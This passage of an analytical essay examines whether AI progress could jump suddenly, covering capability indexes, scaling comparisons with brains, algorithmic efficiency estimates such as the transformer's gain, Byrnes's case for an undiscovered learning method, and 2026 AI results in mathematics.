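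The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning problems with only five attempts at each, showed no speedup. It had only about a year of data from before the change, so it may have missed a speedup. But the other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to get them right. Progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

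A straight line on the index also doesn't mean that ability is growing by equal amounts. On scales like this, a one-unit gain might raise a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50 to 73 percent, and another unit would raise it to 88 percent. Those steps are equal by definition, but nobody has shown that they are equally useful or equally hard to achieve.

The record rises in steps. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* reports that the record hardly moved for some time after June 2026, and that GPT-6 Astra then raised it from 163 to 169 in one release. Six points is about five months of progress at the current rate. But Epoch AI's trend line had kept rising in the meantime and was due to reach 169 in December, so the new model was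 at most a few months early, though the increase looks like a leap when only the two latest records are compared.

### One skill seven months ahead

One skill can be well ahead of the overall trend. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this claim with an index of about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

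The evidence on finding software flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations were 262 percent above their 2025 level by May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, received one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

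*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on single hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many stages. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. Moderate gains on each stage could produce a result like that, because the chances of success at each stage multiply.

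The model's size probably contributed as well. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits earlier trends once we account for its larger size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking skills still crossed a threshold and became dangerous. That seems fair. A seven-month lead is small by historical standards, but it matters a great deal to someone who has to fix software before attackers can exploit it.

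### Tripling a model and tripling a brain

Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. If the unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size is right, models grew about 1,200-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or more than six triplings.

Those two models can't show what a single tripling does, partly because the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was more than four triplings at once. Families of models that differ mainly in size are more informative, and Epoch AI's index includes several from Meta:

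| Family | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain per tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion parameters, 98 points | 70 billion, 114 points | about 7 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters, 115 points | 405 billion, 129 points | about 4 points |

These figures are rough. For example, the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored slightly below the 13-billion one. But they suggest that tripling a model's size, with similar training data, improves it as much as three to six months of progress at the current rate. That improvement is useful but far smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and people.

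This counts against the idea that tripling the size of any capable learning system brings a leap in general ability. It doesn't rule out a threshold at some larger size, since a chimpanzee's ancestors could also have doubled their brains several times without inventing science. We would also expect this result if culture explains most of the gap between humans and apes. Even the smallest Llama learned from a vast amount of human writing, whereas a chimpanzee inherits only a few traditions. So a small and a large model from the same family are more like two people with the same education than like an ape and a human.

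The comparison with brains is loose, because parameters are closer to connections than to neurons, and each neuron has thousands of connections. Developers also tend to give larger models more training data, whereas a human childhood is perhaps twice as long as a chimpanzee's. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen 3.5 Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 397 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion at a time. It scores 147, compared with 129 for the largest Llama 3.1, which is about the same size and uses all of its parameters every time.

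Newer models can outperform much larger, older ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, has about a fiftieth of GPT-4's estimated parameters and scores 145, 19 points higher than GPT-4. A brain a fiftieth the size of ours would weigh about 26 grams, and no animal with a brain that small comes close to human abilities.

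## Whether a small change in AI design could yield a large jump

Alibaba's small model can outscore GPT-4 because developers now have better designs, better data and better ways to train. Nobody knows how many such improvements remain. If a large one remains, finding it could put AI well above its trend within months. Steven Byrnes, who argued that AI has not yet fully taken part in producing culture, thinks such a jump will probably happen.

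### A compact method waiting to be found

Byrnes's 2025 case starts from the cortex, which contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He regards the cortex as one general learning method that starts out knowing almost nothing. The method has to be compact because humans have only about 25,000 genes to specify it and the rest of the body.

Rough arithmetic supports him. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, and storing even one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, over 100,000 times as much. The genome is too small to specify each connection in an adult brain, so it must encode rules for growing a brain and for learning.

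Byrnes adds that little evolved after the split from chimpanzees, yet humans then invented farming, science and rockets without any redesign of the brain. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that language models lack it, and that someone will find it, probably in 5 to 25 years.

He expects the new method to need very little compute. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, mostly in 2022, and Byrnes guesses that the new method could reach human level with 1,000 times less. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10^15 operations per second at full speed, would finish in

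2 × 10^22 / (10 × 10^15) = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days.

Tens of thousands of groups could then build such a system. Byrnes thinks going from the first impressive results to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two calendar years.

The factor of 1,000 is based on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, not on a measurement. One of his readers estimated that a human lifetime takes roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. That is 15 times Byrnes's figure but still about 70 times less than GPT-4's training used, so the brain looks efficient on either estimate.

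### A good design and a large brain

Byrnes's argument implies that size and design are complementary. Mice also have a layered cortex, so if the cortex's design is the key to human intelligence, it evolved long before humans did. Mice still can't do algebra, which suggests that the design also needs size. In our ancestors, this already good design grew larger over about two million years.

AI developers may be doing this in the opposite order. They already have enormous computing power but, if Byrnes is right, lack the good design. Once they found it, they could run it at full size almost immediately, so the discovery could have more sudden effects in AI than it had in evolution.

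However, this makes the comparison with chimpanzees less useful to him. If chimpanzees already had the method, the human gain is evidence that enlarging a good design can greatly increase ability, not that a small change to the design can. His case for an undiscovered method then has to rest on how much any brain learns from so little compute and data.

Some critics doubt that the brain's method is simple. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model. He also points out that a short description can take a long time to find. A 30-page guide could explain most of what makes modern language models work, but researchers needed many years to learn what to put in it. Another critic suspects that the cortex does roughly what language models do, and that the important differences lie in brain structures beneath it. In that case, developers might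 add the missing parts to existing models one at a time.

Other critics point to rivals of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Several newer designs, including Mamba and RWKV, match its performance but do not greatly exceed it, which suggests that they all share a limit that no change of architecture would remove. But developers train all of these designs to predict text, so the limit could come from the training instead. The results are therefore good evidence against a large gain from changing a language model's architecture, but weak evidence about systems that learn in other ways.

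### Would weaker versions come first?

Greenblatt mainly replies that people would build a worse version of the new method before a good one. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, but someone would run it in the huge data centers that already exist. It could then automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Byrnes thinks the existing stockpile of chips makes the jump larger, while Greenblatt expects it to bring the inefficient versions into use earlier, which would spread the gain out.

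Evolution gives some support to Greenblatt's view. Natural selection keeps only changes that help right away, so the brain's method must have many parts that were useful before the others existed. One reader objected that inventors developed the steam engine through many working versions, but someone copying a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The objection is fair for researchers who copy the brain, but not for those who invent their own method.

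Byrnes accepts that weaker versions will exist but expects hardly anyone to notice them. A new method attracts money and attention only when it can do something language models can't, and they can already do a great deal. He thinks the new method will be nearly finished by the time it passes them. This is his best answer, because it explains how steady work on an obscure method could look like a jump to everyone else. The apparent size of the jump would depend on how fast the method was improving when it overtook language models.

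Both men cite the board game Go. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to beyond the best in 25 hours. But Go programs in general had taken many years to get through the human range. Greenblatt adds that language models would correspond to the earlier Go programs, which played quite well. Language models would therefore already be doing a large share of human work when the new method arrived.

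Byrnes concedes that people seldom overlook a very profitable idea for long. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new baseball bat shape. They show that simple ideas can go unnoticed, but few of these had thousands of well-paid researchers looking for them.

### Multipliers and exponents

An algorithmic efficiency gain is a change in method that achieves the same performance with less compute. How large a jump a new method could produce depends on whether it reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every model size or by a larger factor for larger models.

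A constant multiplier saves the same factor everywhere. A better exponent changes the slope of the scaling law. Suppose the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C^0.9. The saving is then C/C^0.9, or C^0.1, which grows with C:

| Compute with the old method | With a constant 100-fold saving | With the better exponent | Saving from the better exponent |
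|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^13 | 10^13.5 | 32-fold |
| 10^20 | 10^18 | 10^18 | 100-fold |
| 10^25 | 10^23 | 10^22.5 | 316-fold |

A researcher who tested both methods on small models would prefer the constant multiplier, and would be wrong about large ones.

Developers would probably spend their whole budget on the new method instead of saving money. With 10^25 operations, they could then reach a level that would take the old method 10^(25/0.9), or about 10^27.8, operations, which is about 600 times as much compute. The compute used for leading models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the discovery would equal about four and a half years of that growth. If developers had made it when their budgets were only 10^20 operations, it would have equaled about three and a half years, so a later discovery produces a larger jump.

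By the same measure, a constant 1,000-fold saving equals about five years of growth in compute. That is large, but Byrnes's bolder prediction is that the smaller amount of compute will be enough for human-level intelligence, which GPT-4 didn't have even with the larger amount.

### How much the transformer gained

The transformer is the obvious precedent for a design change that might yield a large jump. Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can look back directly at any earlier word. When Jared Kaplan and colleagues compared the two in 2020, LSTMs predicted words near the beginning of a passage about as well as transformers did, but did worse on later words, where there was more earlier text to keep track of.

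Estimates of the gain from the transformer differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it was equivalent to using about seven times as much compute, or to nearly two years of algorithmic progress. The paper adds that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that possibility by training small models of both kinds at many sizes. They fitted these curves to the part of the error above the floor:

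- LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

The transformer has the better exponent, so its advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By these exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies that ratio by about 2.4. If we extend the curves to lower compute, they cross at around 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM would have looked better.

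Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from their experiments to estimate a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute budgets and a 352-fold gain for early transformers at 2023 budgets. The second estimate is very uncertain because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the 2023 budgets were tens of thousands of times larger than the compute used in their experiments. They also warn that nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

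Whether the transformer counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues quote an estimate from Ho's group that the transformer brought a 60-fold gain, much higher than sevenfold. That gain equals about four years of progress at the group's overall rate of 2.83-fold a year, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity. But that rate includes the transformer's own contribution. If other improvements added only about 30 percent a year, the same gain would equal nearly 16 years of progress.

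People didn't experience the transformer as a jump of that size. The models of 2017 were too small to get the full benefit, which grew over the following years as budgets did. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, switching then might have brought a gain of several hundredfold at once.

### What the other improvements added up to

Most other changes to the design have had small effects. Gundlach and colleagues removed several improvements that developers had made to the transformer after 2017 and found almost the same exponent without them, so the improvements had acted as constant multipliers. Most of the individual changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for all the changes between the LSTM and a modern transformer predicted a 21.7-fold gain on small models, but the actual gain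 was 7.9-fold.

A change in how developers divided their compute between parameters and training data mattered more than most changes of architecture. Kaplan's group had recommended putting most extra compute into more parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann's group found that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate had reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold by 2023. Experts had missed this simple idea, though only for two years. It saved little compute until models became large, and testing it took many expensive training runs.

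They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, and attribute 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the new division of compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can move the total as low as 485-fold or as high as about 36,000-fold. Ho's group had estimated 22,000-fold. On either total, progress looks more like long periods of refinement with an occasional large step than a steady stream of ideas.

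The reported speed of progress therefore depends on the comparison. A series of ever-larger transformers gains about 63 percent in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM. If the baseline is a slightly simpler transformer, the series gains nothing after an initial doubling, because its models differ only in size.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that improvements to the core learning method since the transformer add up to less than tenfold. He checks this against nanochat, a program that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing time, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. His rough breakdown of the 600-fold drop in cost is

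6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data) = 600.

These factors are guesses he chose to fit the total, but they show how several moderate changes can together cut the cost dramatically.

One commenter disputed his low figure, listing more than a dozen newer techniques that Gundlach's group hadn't tested. One of these, a training method called Muon, may roughly halve the computing needed by itself. Gundlach answered that these techniques fell outside the period his group studied. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million on more powerful chips. The techniques that helped DeepSeek most also work best at large scale.

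The highest estimate is that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell 16- to 60-fold a year. It comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which compares models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the main training run. One commenter objects that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models can easily look efficient by comparison.

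### What a low estimate would mean for a jump

Byrnes thinks his low estimate makes a sudden takeoff more likely. If researchers got close to the transformer's best efficiency soon after inventing it, they might do the same with the next method, without a long period of weaker versions. He doesn't consider one example strong evidence. Nanochat is also some evidence against the example, because data, code and learning methods together cut the cost 100-fold over seven years, after the architecture was in place.

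One of his readers drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if better software brings only modest gains without more compute, AI systems that do AI research will quickly run out of improvements, and takeoff will slow until someone builds more chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that such algorithms could support an argument for or against a rapid feedback loop in software, depending on other assumptions.

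I would put more weight on a practical difficulty that Gundlach's group raises, which is that some methods look unimpressive, or even harmful, until researchers test them at large scale. A small group with a few chips could invent the method Byrnes has in mind and still miss its value, so a large developer is more likely to find it first.

### Reasoning as a change of method

The largest recent change was in how models are trained, and they still use the transformer. Developers create a reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned from text. They have it work through problems at length, use a program to check the final answers, and reinforce the kinds of reasoning that led to correct ones.

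Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used for the main training run would have. That compute usually takes about 20 months to grow tenfold. However, reasoning models also cost much more to run. On Epoch AI's index, the one-time gain was smaller, and the lasting effect was on the pace of progress.

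Weaker versions of this idea came first. For about two years before OpenAI trained a model to reason, people had improved ordinary models' answers by telling them to think step by step. This was unreliable, but it was public and anyone could measure how well it worked. OpenAI's model was a large improvement on a familiar technique, much as Greenblatt would expect.

It was also a modest change compared with building a new kind of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that people who say AI needs a "new paradigm" should also say how large a change they mean. It lists the main discoveries behind language models, from neural networks (1950s) through deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), and chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) to reasoning (2024). Replacing the transformer would undo only the last few of these, whereas replacing neural networks would undo them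 all. An Astral Codex Ten reader adds that if scaling stopped producing gains, all the large developers could start looking for new methods at the same time.

### Memory and continual learning

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while in use, is a leading candidate for the next design change that could yield a large jump. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares language models to a brain with no hippocampus. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, so they don't overwrite old ones, while the cortex changes slowly. A language model's parameters also change gradually, but only in large batches before release. Many researchers consider the lack of continual learning a major obstacle to AI with the breadth of human abilities, and some consider it the biggest.

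Yudkowsky and Soares gave long-term memory as an example of a single missing piece that could dramatically improve an AI.

But AI doesn't have to gain memory all at once, and saved notes and further training are already crude substitutes for it. One of Byrnes's critics expects continual learning to work badly at first and then improve, even if its usefulness rises sharply once it becomes reliable. Byrnes doubts that developers can get true continual learning by extending language models, because he thinks the models' abilities come almost entirely from imitating human text.

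### Have language models stalled?

That belief led Byrnes to predict in 2025 that language models would run into a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. He thought they would help researchers the way code editors and search engines do, without becoming researchers themselves. He counted reasoning training and tool use as part of a language model, so progress from either is evidence against his prediction.

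In mathematics, at least, he was wrong that existing human knowledge is the ceiling, because AI has found answers that were not part of it. De Toffoli and Duede list the results of 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released solutions to hundreds of other open questions.

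VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Mathematics also suits reasoning training unusually well. Byrnes's test of general intelligence was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Success in mathematics doesn't show that language models can do that, but it makes his confidence that they never will much harder to justify.

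### What the Riemann proof says about hidden ideas

Byrnes used an unsolved problem in mathematics to explain how a simple method of learning could remain undiscovered. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, even though a proof had long carried a million-dollar prize. Byrnes pointed out that a proof could still be simple, because many proofs look elegant once someone has found them.

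On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical writing, but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

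So the example no longer illustrates a simple idea that everyone had missed. The first proof was enormous, and a language model helped find it by doing far more work than a person could. A short proof may still exist. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true", and Terence Tao as distinguishing a result's first proof from its right one. If someone finds a short proof, Byrnes could use the example again. For now, the case shows only that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery.

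Partial results also came first, giving anyone following the problem about three months of warning. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had shown that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6 percent. AI proved a weaker form of the hypothesis in October, and human experts worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

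Three months is a short time, and the August result was itself a large jump. Mathematicians had raised the proven percentage by less than one point since 1989, so an increase of more than 25 points equalled roughly 1,000 years of progress at the old rate. That is a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, yet Epoch AI's index shows no comparable break in the models' general ability. No one has announced a new architecture either, so fairly steady improvement in AI can evidently produce a huge jump on a particular problem.

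Byrnes doubted that language models would discover his method, and added that he would hardly care if they did, because the jump would follow either way. But a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis could plausibly help design a better way to learn. It could measure the results of small experiments automatically, much as Lean checks a proof. It would still need a lot of compute for each test of a method that shows its value only at large scale.
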